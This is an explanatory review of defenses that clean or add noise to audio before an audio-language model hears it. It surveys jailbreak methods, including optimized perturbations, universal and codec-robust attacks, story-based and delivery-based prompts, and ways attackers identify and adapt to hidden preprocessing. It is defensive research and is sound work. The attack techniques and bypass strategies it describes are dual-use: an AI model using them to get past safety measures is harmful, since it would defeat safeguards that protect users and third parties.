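# Cleaning and randomizing audio input to defend audio-language models against jailbreaks

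## How sound reaches the model and where a defense can act

An audio-language model takes sound as input through an audio encoder, without first converting it to a transcript. A person can ask it a question aloud and get an answer in text or speech. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets them to comply anyway. Jailbreaks can work through the wording of a request or through the sound itself. An adversarial perturbation, for example, is a small change to the audio, found by optimization, that alters the model's output. It can be so quiet that a listener notices only the original question.

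One family of defenses acts on the recording before the model processes it. The defender adds noise, filters or compresses the sound, or regenerates the speech with another model. Such a transformation is called input purification if it is meant to remove an adversarial perturbation while keeping what the speaker said. In randomized smoothing, the defender runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of one recording and combines the outputs. Neither approach changes the model's weights, so an operator can use either with a model somebody else trained. Researchers have tested these defenses mostly on open-weight or in-house research models of modest size, and much less on large commercial systems.

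### From waveform to language model

A microphone turns air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second. Each measurement, called a sample, gives the amplitude at that instant, which software usually stores as a number between −1 and 1. The full list of samples is the waveform. Most of the models below take audio at 16,000 samples a second (16 kHz), so the waveform for ten seconds of speech has 160,000 numbers.

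Software then cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and measures the energy at different frequencies in each one. The result is a spectrogram, a grid with time along one side and frequency along the other. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) gives settings that are common across the field: windows of 25 milliseconds, a new window every 10 milliseconds, and 128 frequency bands on the mel scale, which spaces the bands roughly as human hearing does. Each window covers 400 samples, and ten seconds of speech become 1,000 columns of 128 values. Most systems take the logarithm of those values to produce a log-mel spectrogram.

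The audio encoder, a neural network, then turns the columns into embeddings, the vectors that a language model works on. *Voxtral* (2025) describes a typical design from Mistral AI, which uses the 640-million-parameter encoder of Whisper large-v3, a widely used speech recognizer. Convolutional layers halve the rate from 100 columns a second to 50, attention layers process the result, and a small adapter reduces the rate to 12.5 vectors a second, so ten seconds of speech become 125 vectors. The adapter saves computation, because half an hour of audio at 50 vectors a second would take up 90,000 positions in the language model's input. The audio model in the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) also runs at 12.5 vectors a second, and according to the report, the language model processes these vectors in the same way as text embeddings. *FireRedAudio* (2026) reduces the rate in the same steps. Qwen2-Audio-7B,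 a frequent target in jailbreak research, compresses less, keeping one vector for about every 40 milliseconds, or about 25 a second, according to *I'll Keep an Ear Out* (2026).

Some models differ at this stage. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) distinguish continuous models, which work as just described, from discrete models, which convert sound into tokens from a fixed list. They found that continuous models were more common. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) is a discrete model. Its codec, which compresses and restores audio, replaces every 600 samples of 24 kHz sound with one of 4,096 codes, producing 40 tokens a second. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) combines the two approaches. It quantizes each frame into 20 tokens, adds up their embeddings, and merges the frames into 6.25 vectors a second. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) has no separate encoder and passes the spectrogram to the language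 model through little more than a linear projection.

Input cleaning belongs near the start of this chain:

recording → **defense** → spectrogram → audio encoder → adapter → language model → answer

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts changes to the spectrogram, as well as to the raw audio, as input defenses if they come before the encoder extracts its features. Commercial systems already have a place for such processing. The reference for OpenAI's Realtime API, which lets developers build voice applications on the company's models, lists an optional noise-reduction filter that acts on incoming audio before the model receives it. OpenAI offers the filter to improve the model's perception of speech, not for security, but a purifier would sit in the same place. A customer who only rents a model could also clean the audio before sending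 it.

Every pipeline alters the recording. Resampling from 24 kHz to 16 kHz removes all frequencies above 8 kHz, and *Apertus 1.5* rescales each input to a standard peak level. A perturbation that works on a real system has already survived steps like these.

### Why sound is easier to attack than text

Every stage of a continuous model is differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can compute a gradient. The gradient measures how much a slight change in each of the 160,000 samples would change the probability of a chosen reply. Attackers usually choose a reply that opens by agreeing, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The attacker then adjusts all the samples at once to make that reply more likely, recomputes the gradient and repeats.

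Text can't be changed in arbitrarily small steps as audio can, because words are discrete. Attacks on text therefore have to search through substitutions. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024), an early study by Amazon's AWS AI Labs of jailbreaks on speech models, says this search requires a lot of computation.

The large number of samples also helps the attacker. Let $g$ be the gradient of the attacker's objective and $\delta$ the perturbation, each a list of $M$ numbers, one per sample. A small perturbation changes the objective by about $g \cdot \delta$, a sum of $M$ small contributions, and the attacker can choose $\delta$ so that they all have the same sign. In random noise the contributions mostly cancel. Noise with the same total energy as the best-aligned perturbation typically has about $1/\sqrt{M}$ of its effect, or 1/400 for ten seconds of 16 kHz audio. This calculation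 is only a rough guide because it treats the model as linear, but it fits Peri and colleagues' observation that random noise rarely jailbroke models on which much quieter optimized perturbations nearly always succeeded.

Discrete models interrupt the gradient because they pick the nearest code from a list, and a small change to the input usually doesn't change which code they pick. This makes attacks harder but still possible. Chen and colleagues attacked discrete models with perturbations computed on continuous ones. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025), who benchmarked twelve audio-language models in *JALMBench*, suggest that discrete tokens may also preserve more of the model's text-based safety training.

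To say how small a perturbation is, researchers use a norm, a single number for the size of a list of changes. Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022), in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, give the standard form of the condition, in which the norm of $\delta$ must not exceed a limit $\epsilon$. Audio research mostly uses two norms:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

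An L-infinity bound limits the change to each sample, while an L2 bound limits the overall size of the change and lets the attacker distribute it across samples in any way. With an L2 limit of 0.4 on a ten-second recording, the attacker could change all 160,000 samples by 0.001 each, which is faint, or change a single sample by 0.4, which is a loud click.

Neither norm measures what people notice. Shifting a whole recording by ten milliseconds changes almost every sample, often by a large amount, but sounds identical. Slower speech or a different accent also falls far outside any small bound, so a guarantee stated in either norm does not cover such changes. Papers also do not always enforce the bounds they define. Peri and colleagues defined an L-infinity limit but ran their attacks without it because the perturbations were quiet anyway.

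### Decibels

Audio researchers more often report loudness relative to the speech. If $x$ is the original recording, the signal-to-perturbation ratio is

$$10 \log_{10} \frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \;=\; 20 \log_{10} \frac{\|x\|_2}{\|\delta\|_2}$$

in decibels. The signal-to-noise ratio has the same formula, with the noise that the defender adds in place of $\delta$. A higher signal-to-perturbation ratio means a quieter attack, and a higher signal-to-noise ratio means quieter defensive noise. To get back to amplitude, raise 10 to the power of minus the decibels divided by 20.

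| Ratio | Amplitude relative to the speech | Energy relative to the speech |
|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 0.1% (one thousandth) | one millionth |
| 48 dB | 0.4% | about 1/63,000 |
| 30 dB | 3.2% | 1/1,000 |
| 24 dB | 6.3% | about 1/250 |
| 10 dB | 32% (about a third) | 1/10 |
| 0 dB | 100% | equal |

If the original audio is 60 dB above the perturbation and 24 dB above the defender's added noise, the noise is 36 dB stronger than the perturbation, or about 63 times its amplitude.

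Both ratios average over the whole recording, so they can understate how audible a short noise is. In a ten-second clip, half a second of noise as loud as the speech gives a ratio of 13 dB, although anyone would hear it plainly.

### The wager behind purification

Purification relies on the perturbation being more fragile than the words. Peri and colleagues argue that the speech encoder tolerates added random noise, while the same noise can "drown out" the perturbation. Encoders should tolerate noise because a spoken word lasts for many windows and spreads over many frequency bands, so it can still be recognized when some of them are damaged. They also learn from enormous amounts of speech (20 million hours for Qwen3-Omni). The perturbation, by contrast, is fitted to the exact sample values of one recording and the gradients of one model.

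The perturbation may be less fragile than it looks. In the linear approximation, a perturbation $\delta$ contributes $g \cdot \delta$. Adding random noise $n$ contributes a further $g \cdot n$, which is usually small, and leaves $g \cdot \delta$ unchanged. If the model were linear, noise would not remove the attack, however loud it was. Noise can work only because the model is strongly nonlinear. The attacker may have found a small region of inputs that produce compliance, in which case random noise will move the recording out of that region. Filters and codecs act more directly, since they can delete any part of $\delta$ that lies in the parts of the signal they discard.

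The size of the pocket where the model complies depends partly on when the attacker stopped. Peri and colleagues ended each attack at the first harmful and relevant reply, which is a sensible way to measure how little perturbation it takes to jailbreak an undefended model. But stopping there probably leaves the recording only just inside the pocket, where the perturbation is easiest to disrupt. An attacker who expects a defense can keep optimizing until the perturbation has a margin, as adaptive attacks do with knowledge of the defense in place.

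### What different attackers can know

A white-box attacker can compute gradients through the model but may not know what preprocessing comes before it. In work on images, *Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples via Attack-Invariant Features* (2021) considers an attacker who has a copy of the preprocessing model, one who trains a similar model as a stand-in, and one who approximates its gradient. To approximate the gradient for audio, the attacker runs the recording through the cleaning step, computes the model's gradient at the cleaned version, and applies it to the original as though the step had changed nothing. A purifier that keeps the speech intact returns something close to its input, so this approximation is often good, and the lack of a usable gradient in the cleaning step adds little protection by itself. If the step is random, the attacker can know what kind of noise the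 defender uses but not the exact noise that will be applied to the next recording.

A transfer attacker has no gradients for the target model, so they compute the perturbation on a different model, the surrogate, and hope it also works on the target. They don't know the defense in advance and can only guess at it, perhaps by putting likely cleaning steps in front of the surrogate. Transfer attacks are much weaker even without a defense. Peri and colleagues report an average success rate of about 10%, against 90% for white-box attacks.

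A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and read outputs. Sitawarin and colleagues used image classifiers to measure how much a hidden preprocessing step hinders this attacker. One standard attack needed an average L2 change of 3.7 to fool a classifier with no preprocessing, and 28.5 when the images first went through a step, such as resizing or compression, that the attacker didn't know about. But the researchers could identify common preprocessing steps from the system's answers, often within a few hundred queries, and an attack that used this knowledge was as effective as if the step were absent. Identification may be slower with a language model, because its replies vary between runs, whereas these classifiers returned a fixed label for each image. Even so, it seems unwise to rely on a cleaning step staying secret.

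Over-the-air attackers play the sound through a loudspeaker instead of uploading a file. They may or may not have the model's gradients. They do not control what the microphone picks up, because echoes in the room distort the perturbation. Chen and colleagues found that these echoes made earlier attacks much less successful. When they included simulated echoes in the optimization, their attack reached 88% success with full control over the spoken request and 70% when the attacker could only add sound after someone else's request. Since rooms distort audio unpredictably, an attack optimized for many rooms may also work against some purifiers, even if the attacker didn't plan for them.

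How to read the decibel figures also depends on whether the attacker is the user. A defense that forces attacks to become audible is much more useful when the attacker adds sound to another person's request, because that person might notice something odd. Users jailbreaking their own sessions have no one to hide from and can make the perturbation as loud as they like.

### Scoring attacks and defenses

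Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains a harmful, relevant answer. Relevance is important for judging defenses that alter sound. Peri and colleagues asked a model about laundering money and got a harmless explanation of lending money. Another model, asked about improvised firearms, gave confused advice on permits and shooting ranges, which their judge labeled unsafe but irrelevant. These answers don't count as jailbreaks under their rule, but they also don't show that the models recognized and refused a harmful request.

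Another language model usually judges whether an attack succeeded. Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each reply from 1 (safest) to 5 (most unsafe) and counted 4 and above as success. On 180 replies that people also checked, GPT-4o agreed with them very closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is perfect), and its false-positive rate was 1.7%.

Papers differ more in the denominator they use for attack success rates than in how they judge responses. Peri and colleagues counted only the requests that a model had answered safely before the attack, while Feng and colleagues counted all 100 harmful requests in their set. Some evaluations also allow many attempts at each request and count a success if any one works. Two papers can therefore report quite different rates for much the same weakness.

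The benign refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a system refuses. It needs a baseline because, even with no added defense, ten open models tested by Feng and colleagues refused an average of 17% of harmless spoken requests. The rate also misses a failure that audio cleaning can easily cause, in which the model answers the wrong question. In experiments by Peri and colleagues, one model was asked how urbanization affects local water systems and talked about the organization of facts.

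Word error rate gets closer to that problem. It adds up the word substitutions, deletions and insertions in a transcript and divides by the number of words actually spoken:

$$\text{word error rate} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

In the seven-word question "What are the methods to launder money", replacing "launder" with "lend" and dropping "the" each give a word error rate of 14%, but only the first changes what is being asked. Audio-language models answer without producing a transcript, so to measure the rate, testers have to run a separate speech recognizer on the cleaned audio or ask the model itself to transcribe it. OpenAI's Realtime API can supply a transcript from a separate model, but OpenAI tells developers to treat it as guidance rather than an exact record of the audio-language model's input.

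## Deciding which attacks input cleaning could remove

A purifier is meant to keep the words, so it can stop only attacks that depend on something else in the recording. Researchers usually classify audio jailbreaks by how the attacker makes them. Feng and colleagues group them by the stage they target: the wording, the voice, the waveform or the encoder's internal vectors. Peng and colleagues separate text jailbreaks read aloud from attacks that exist only in audio. For choosing a defense, it is more useful to classify attacks by what in the recording makes them work: a quiet optimized perturbation, an added sound that people can hear, an ordinary change in the voice or signal, or the words themselves.

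Quiet optimized perturbations are the most promising target for input cleaning, because they can be removed without losing any of the speech and even slight damage may disable them. The results depend on the transformation, however. Wang, Na and colleagues (2026), in *GRM*, confined a perturbation to 48 of the 128 mel bands and got Qwen2-Audio to give harmful answers to 92% of requests. Adding Gaussian noise reduced this only to 91%, while local smoothing reduced it to 57%. Attackers can also design a perturbation to survive a particular cleaning step. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (2026) describes perturbations optimized in the internal representation of a neural codec instead of in the waveform. At equal loudness, these survived compression better than ordinary perturbations, because a codec preserves its own representation and discards much of an ordinary perturbation.

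Attackers who don't need to hide can add a separate, audible sound, such as the suffix Chen and colleagues used in *AudioJailbreak*, and cleaning has had mixed results against such sounds. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, optimized a noise clip that made Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen". This is hijacking rather than jailbreaking, but the cleaning problem is similar. The neural codec EnCodec stopped the clip completely at 12 kilobits per second and below. With a noise-reduction filter at full strength, the clip still succeeded 70% of the time, and weaker settings had no effect. Sadasivan and colleagues expect attackers to adapt to such defenses. Their own attack failed under time shifts until they included random shifts in the optimization. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports another audible noise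 that denoising and other transformations could not effectively remove.

Ordinary changes of accent, emotion, speed, pitch or background noise can also determine whether a model refuses. Best-of-N jailbreaking exploits this by submitting many variants of a request until the model answers one. These recordings contain no perturbation for a purifier to find, and purifying them may make attacks more successful. Wang and colleagues applied one random edit to each spoken request, using two existing sets of edits. When they then added Gaussian noise, attack success rose from 48% to 57% for one set and from 49% to 63% for the other. With 104 test requests, these increases amount to 9 and 14 more harmful answers. Smoothing changed either rate by at most three percentage points. *Jailbreak-AudioBench* (2025) found that, in the three models it examined, the encoder's features grouped recordings mainly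 by the type of edit, not by what the speaker said. This may explain the increases, because cleaning is also an edit and may move a recording to another group without returning it to where the unedited request would have been.

If the words carry the attack, a transformation that preserves speech preserves the attack too.

### When a perturbation carries meaning

Perturbations and words are not always easy to tell apart. In *I am bad*, Gupta, Khachaturov and Mullins (2025) studied SALMONN-7B, an open model that takes in sound through two encoders, Whisper and a sound classifier called BEATs. They altered each of five short clips, including a song and a child asking about the highest mountain in the world, to make the model more likely to produce sentences from a list of 66 derogatory ones. They left the text prompt empty during optimization so that the result would not depend on any particular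 request.

The researchers tested each clip by playing it to the model alongside a written harmful request. The test set had 140 requests, all of which the model refused without a jailbreak. Because the request is text, an audio purifier can change only the sound that gets the model to answer.

Gupta and colleagues recorded how Whisper transcribed each clip as they optimized it. Whisper first transcribed the song as "Perfect Love" and later as "I'm a bigot man!" The transcript of the child's question became "Human is the hate that's mounting in the world." People could not make out these words in the noise. Many transcripts were in the first person, and attack success tended to jump when the transcript became especially unpleasant. The researchers conclude that the optimization had encoded hostile speech, and that this gave the model a toxic persona to continue.

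The attacks also worked without hostile speech. When the researchers restricted the perturbation to make it hard to notice, all the transcripts stayed correct, and the attacks still succeeded on 7% to 40% of requests. A defender therefore can't rely on reading the transcript to catch them.

The researchers then degraded nine of the jailbreaks in four ways. Before degradation, the average success rate was 30%.

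- Playing the clip through a loudspeaker and recording it on a phone lowered success by 17 percentage points on average, and lowered it for all nine.
- A denoising algorithm lowered it by 9 points, with results ranging from a 28-point fall to a 5-point rise.
- Silencing short segments lowered it by 7 points.
- A band-pass filter, which removes everything outside a chosen frequency range, raised it by 1.5 points.

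These figures come from a small test. The hate-related categories used for most of the experiments contain 60 requests, so each request accounts for 1.7 percentage points and the band-pass result is effectively no change.

Meaningful content might survive cleaning because denoisers and codecs are designed to preserve whatever resembles speech, and these perturbations had come to resemble speech in the encoder's representations. Such a message could also tolerate some damage, as a spoken word can. But the experiments did not test this explanation directly, and the results fit it only partly. Denoising did not reduce the success rate of a one-second burst of noise, optimized to work in front of many clips, in either of two tests. But it cut the success rate of the song, whose transcript had become hostile partway through optimization, from 40% to 12%.

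*Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025) describes a later attack designed to produce this resemblance. It optimizes a single perturbation so that the encoder's output matches its output for a chosen command. The perturbation worked on speakers not used in the optimization, while random noise failed completely. A purifier that preserves the encoder's response to real speech could also preserve this imitation, so listening to the cleaned recording is a poor way to check whether the attack has been removed.

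### Which frequencies carry one attack

Filtering out attacks would be simple if they occupied one part of the spectrum. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for such a region in AdvWave-P, an attack that changed each audio sample by at most 0.01 in their experiments. They tested Qwen2-Audio on 520 harmful requests. The model gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the clean recordings and 76.7% of the perturbed ones.

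The researchers divided each perturbation into eight frequency bands and deleted one band at a time. They added what remained to the original speech and reran the model.

| Band deleted from the perturbation | Share of the perturbation's energy | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0–344 Hz | 10% | 24% |
| 382–725 Hz | 9% | 17% |
| 764–1,117 Hz | 7% | 29% |
| 1,162–1,656 Hz | 10% | 14% |
| 1,722–2,455 Hz | 11% | 11% |
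| 2,554–3,640 Hz | 15% | 7% |
| 3,786–5,396 Hz | 15% | 9% |
| 5,613–8,000 Hz | 24% | 5% |

Deleting any one band stopped most of the attacks. The top band may look the most important because it is the widest and has the most energy. Ranking the bands by energy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by importance, with a rank correlation of 0.95. When the researchers redrew the boundaries to give all eight bands equal energy, the attacks' success rate fell to between 7% and 16% whichever band they deleted.

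They also checked whether the amount of energy removed could explain the damage to the attack. Deleting the same energy in scattered pieces weakened the attack less than deleting a continuous band, especially at low frequencies. Turning down the whole perturbation to remove the same energy left attack success at 75% to 79%. This second comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because turning the perturbation down changes the waveform much less than deleting a band does.

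When the researchers used a finer division of sixteen bands, deleting 7,520–7,960 Hz reduced attack success to 10%, the largest drop for any of those bands. They had no matched comparison, so they could not tell whether those frequencies were special.

The attack seems to require most of its eight bands together. Single bands had success rates of 2% or less. In a subset of 50 requests, seven bands together had a success rate of 28%, and all eight had 80%.

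If the attacker does not expect a filter, the defender does not need to find the one right band and can choose frequencies that speech can do without. The top band is a natural candidate because ordinary telephone calls have long left out most of it and remained intelligible. Removing the bottom band would be riskier because it contains the fundamental frequencies of the voice. Chen, Kim and colleagues don't recommend a filter there and did not measure how it would affect speech. Their experiment also deleted parts of the perturbation alone, whereas a real filter acts on the speech and the perturbation together.

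An attacker who expects the filter can rebuild the perturbation in the frequencies that remain. In a pilot with 20 requests, the researchers optimized new perturbations using random selections of about half the frequency bins. These succeeded 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% with no restriction. Perturbations confined to the top band succeeded only 25% of the time, so leaving the attacker a very narrow band does limit the attack, but a filter that narrow would also remove most of the speech. The random selections were scattered across the spectrum, and a filter that keeps only low frequencies might be harder to work around.

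The evidence comes from one attack on one model. The researchers also tried LLaMA-Omni, but it answered 41% of the harmful requests even with clean audio, a baseline too high for comparing bands. The band-pass filter's failure in the SALMONN experiments is another reason not to generalize. AdvWave-P is fitted to one recording at a time, while Gupta and colleagues optimized for a general hostile tone, which may survive more damage to the audio.

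### Attacks with no perturbation to remove

Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, put harmful requests inside stories and had a speech synthesizer read them aloud. The stories came from an existing text jailbreak. The researchers compared a neutral voice with five manners of speaking, such as authoritative or warm, and tested commercial models as well as an open one. These are the attack success rates on JailbreakBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

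| Input | GPT-4o Realtime | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request, neutral voice | 1.0% | 4.3% |
| Story, in writing | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| Story, neutral voice | 47.3% | 88.0% |
| Story, most effective manner of speaking | 66.7% | 88.3% |

The story accounts for most of the increase, although Yu and colleagues emphasize delivery. Delivery added 19 points for GPT-4o Realtime and almost nothing for Gemini. Even these gains are somewhat overstated, because the last row shows the best of five styles, chosen after the results were in. The 98% for Gemini in the study's abstract comes from another set of requests and a different attack, which also rewrote each prompt over up to 30 rounds.

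There is no reason to expect noise, filters or codecs to stop the attack if they leave the story intelligible. Replacing the speaker's voice with a flat synthetic one might remove the effect of delivery. By these figures, that would bring the attack success rate on GPT-4o Realtime back to about 47%, still far above the 1% for a plain request. It would also remove tone of voice from ordinary conversations.

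The attack does not depend on artifacts of synthetic speech, because it also worked with human recordings. When people read 20 of the prompts in a plain voice, the attack succeeded on 45% of them against GPT-4o and 60% against Gemini. An authoritative manner raised both rates by 10 percentage points, but that is only two more prompts per model, too few to tell much about the effect of delivery.

Results for the open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, are harder to interpret. For a neutral voice on the same set of requests, the study reports a success rate of 56% in one place and 80% in another. In 87% of the failed attempts, the model stopped early, repeated itself or did both, rather than refusing. Anyone testing a cleaning step on a small model should check for such failures before crediting the step with a lower attack success rate.

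### Expected benefit by type of attack

The ratings below are judgments based on the evidence above, and they assume that the transformation leaves the speech intelligible. An attacker can combine attack types, for example by adding a perturbation to a story, and cleaning would then remove only part of the attack.

| What carries the attack | Expected benefit of cleaning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet perturbation, attacker unaware of the defense | Often large | Slight damage can disable it, though noise may fail where smoothing works |
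| Quiet perturbation, optimized with the defense in mind | Small or uncertain | The attacker can use whatever the cleaning step keeps |
| Audible added sound | Uncertain | Some codecs remove it, but some added sounds survive denoising |
| Ordinary change of voice or signal | Little, possibly negative | Cleaning creates another variant |
| Persuasive delivery | Small, and only if the voice is replaced | The wording usually does most of the work |
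| Story, role-play or other wording | None | Cleaning is designed to keep the words |

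## Adding random noise before the model listens

The simplest input defense adds a faint random hiss to every recording and runs the model once on the result. Researchers call it time-domain noise flooding because it adds the noise to the waveform rather than the spectrogram. It needs no second model or retraining, and generating the noise takes far less time than generating the model's reply.

### Scaling the noise to the speech

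The noise is usually white and Gaussian. "White" means that it has equal energy at all frequencies, and "Gaussian" means that its values follow a normal distribution. For a recording $x$ of $M$ samples, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. Square every sample and take the average, $P = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i^2$. This is the energy per sample.
2. Choose a signal-to-noise ratio of $R$ decibels.
3. Compute the standard deviation of the noise, $\sigma = \sqrt{P} \cdot 10^{-R/20}$.
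4. Draw $M$ independent values from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, and add one to each sample.
5. Clip anything outside the range −1 to 1 and pass the result to the model.

If the speech has $P = 0.0025$, its typical amplitude, $\sqrt{P}$, is 0.05. Noise at 24 dB then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × 0.063, or about 0.0032. At 60 dB it is 0.05 × 0.001, or 0.00005. A 16-bit audio file stores amplitudes in steps of about 0.00003, so noise at 60 dB changes a typical sample by only a step or two.

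The added noise can end up weaker than the defender intended. Silence lowers $P$, so if a recording is nine parts silence to one part speech, the noise is 10 dB too quiet relative to the speech. An attacker could exploit this by padding an uploaded file with silence, so it is safer to measure $P$ only where someone is speaking. Resampling from 24 kHz to 16 kHz after adding the noise also removes a third of it. The defender should generate new noise for every request, because an attacker can optimize around a fixed pattern.

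Some researchers fix $\sigma$ instead. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) uses standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02, which would give the speech above ratios of 14 and 8 dB. With a fixed $\sigma$, halving the amplitude of the speech lowers the ratio by 6 dB.

### The SpeechGuard experiment

Researchers used noise to defend speech recognizers before anyone applied it to jailbreaks. In *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition*, Rajaratnam and Kalita (2018) detected attacks by adding more and more noise to a recording of a single spoken word until a small classifier changed its answer. Attacked recordings usually needed less noise than ordinary ones, and adding noise across the whole spectrum caught 93% of the attacked recordings. About 10% of the recordings it flagged were harmless. *Adversarial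 Example Devastation and Detection on Speech Recognition System* (2021) reports a similar contrast for a recognizer that transcribes whole sentences.

Peri and colleagues applied the method to audio-language models in *SpeechGuard*. They built four models, each with a 300-million-parameter audio encoder. Two used Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and two used Mistral-7B, with 7 billion. They trained all four to refuse harmful spoken questions. One of the Mistral models, S-Mistral-FT, also had safety training on text. Three of the four learned speech recognition before learning to answer questions.

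The researchers started with 390 harmful questions and kept the 180 that two leading language models both declined to answer. Fifteen speakers of American English read them aloud, and the researchers used each recording at two sampling rates, for 360 in total. Claude 2.1, a language model from Anthropic, judged whether each answer was unsafe and whether it was relevant. The researchers chose its instructions by comparing its labels with their own on 100 answers, and accepted an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 80%. Labels this accurate are good enough to distinguish rates of 90% and 5%, but not to rank defenses that differ by a point or two.

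Without a defense, the white-box attack succeeded on 93% to 97% of the recordings that each model had originally handled safely. The average signal-to-perturbation ratio was between 62 and 68 dB. The researchers then added noise to the attacked recordings. The table gives attack success rates. Its undefended rates are about three to four points lower than those in the main attack experiment.

| Added noise | S-FlanT5, no speech-recognition training | S-FlanT5, with speech-recognition training | S-Mistral | S-Mistral-FT |
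|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 90.9% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| 60 dB | 5.0% | 8.1% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| 48 dB | 0.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| 30 dB | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| 24 dB | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Nearly all of the benefit comes from the quietest noise. Going from 60 to 48 dB helps a little more, but there is no clear trend beyond that. The rise from 0.6% to 2.5% for one of the S-FlanT5 models is a difference of seven recordings at most.

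The attacker in this experiment did not know about the noise. When Peri and colleagues let the attacker prepare for noise at 24 dB, the attack succeeded 68% of the time on the one model they tested, but the perturbation was far louder.

### Why such quiet noise breaks the attack

At 60 dB, the noise has only about 1.3 to 2.5 times the amplitude of the average perturbation. Saying that it "drowns out" the perturbation is misleading, because the perturbation remains almost entirely intact. In a ten-second recording at 16 kHz, only about 1/400 of random noise lines up with the perturbation, so noise with 1.6 times the perturbation's amplitude typically cancels or adds just 0.4% of it.

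*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that a classifier with many inputs can withstand random noise and still be fragile to deliberately chosen perturbations, provided that the boundary between its decisions is nearly flat. By the same reasoning, if the boundary between refusing and complying were flat, an attacker's perturbation just 1% larger than necessary would survive the noise in the example above more than 99% of the time. Most attacks in the experiment did not survive, so either they were barely larger than necessary or the boundary is strongly curved.

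A small margin cannot be the whole explanation. If the recordings lay right on a flat boundary, noise would push about half of them back into refusal and leave the other half compliant. Instead, more than 90% of the successful attacks stopped working. Curvature could account for the rest. Let $c(x)$ measure how strongly the model leans toward complying, with gradient $g$ and matrix of second derivatives $H$. For noise $n$ with standard deviation $\sigma$,

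$$c(x+n) \approx c(x) + g \cdot n + \tfrac{1}{2}\, n^{\top} H n .$$

The middle term averages to zero over many draws of noise, and the last term averages to $\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)$, where the trace $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ sums the curvature over all $M$ directions. If optimization has pushed the recording onto a narrow peak, $c$ drops in most directions, so the trace is strongly negative and noise lowers compliance on average.

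Image classifiers show some evidence of this kind of instability. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) used the same expansion and found larger gradients and stronger curvature around attacked images than around natural ones. Nobody seems to have measured this in an audio-language model.

The stopping rule that Peri and colleagues used may also have contributed. If replies flip from one optimization step to the next, stopping at the first jailbreak selects one that succeeded by chance, and almost any change to the recording will undo it.

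Dziedzic and Krishnan found that the type of disturbance hardly mattered. Gaussian noise, uniform noise, compression and reduced color depth all restored accuracy from 0% under attack to about 85% on one standard set of small images, and each worked best at about the same amount of distortion. An attacker could defeat any of them, without knowing which one was in use, by making the perturbation larger than necessary. If this carries over to audio, the results in the table depend heavily on the attacker having made the perturbation no larger than necessary.

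### Newer models and sturdier attacks

The closest replication supports the original result. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) attacked Qwen2-Audio and found that white noise raised the share of attacked recordings with safe outputs from 20.5% to between 96% and 99%. However, they scored answers by matching phrases, which can count gibberish as safe. As in the original study, they tested recordings that the attacker had optimized without the noise.

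Noise gave the same model almost no protection against *GRM*, the attack by Wang and colleagues, whose success rate fell only from 92% to 91%. The difference probably lies in how the attackers made the perturbations. Wang and colleagues optimized a single perturbation over 80% of a set of 520 spoken requests, for 100 passes through the data, and tested it on the rest. A perturbation that must work on hundreds of different recordings cannot depend on the exact samples of any one of them. A little noise is just one more small variation in the input, so the perturbation can withstand it without the attackers having to plan for it.

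Random noise also barely changed the success rate of an image attack. *FORCE* (2025) describes perturbations designed to transfer between models, which also requires them to work under varied conditions. On one vision-language model, they succeeded 64% of the time without added noise. The rate was 66%, 64% and 63% with Gaussian noise at three strengths, and 65%, 68% and 62% with uniform noise.

A defender can therefore expect noise to stop perturbations fitted to one recording and one model, but to protect much less against universal or transferable ones. Universal perturbations are more practical for attackers, who can make one and reuse it.

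There is little evidence beyond these models. *SmoothGuard* (2025) proposes Gaussian noise for models that take images or audio, but tests it only on images. Feng and colleagues list noise among the known defenses in their 2026 survey. Their tests on ten open models, the broadest comparison available, evaluated a guard model and a defensive prompt but not noise.

### When noise gets a model to answer

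Noise can also make a model comply with a request it would have refused. Peri and colleagues added random noise to harmful questions that contained no attack. They tried three draws of noise on each recording and counted a jailbreak if any answer was unsafe and relevant. Their own models failed on 0.3% to 7.3% of the recordings. SpeechGPT, a public model built on Llama-7B, had handled 158 recordings safely, but noise at 30 dB produced a jailbreak on 32 of them (20.3%) and noise at 60 dB on 35 (22.2%).

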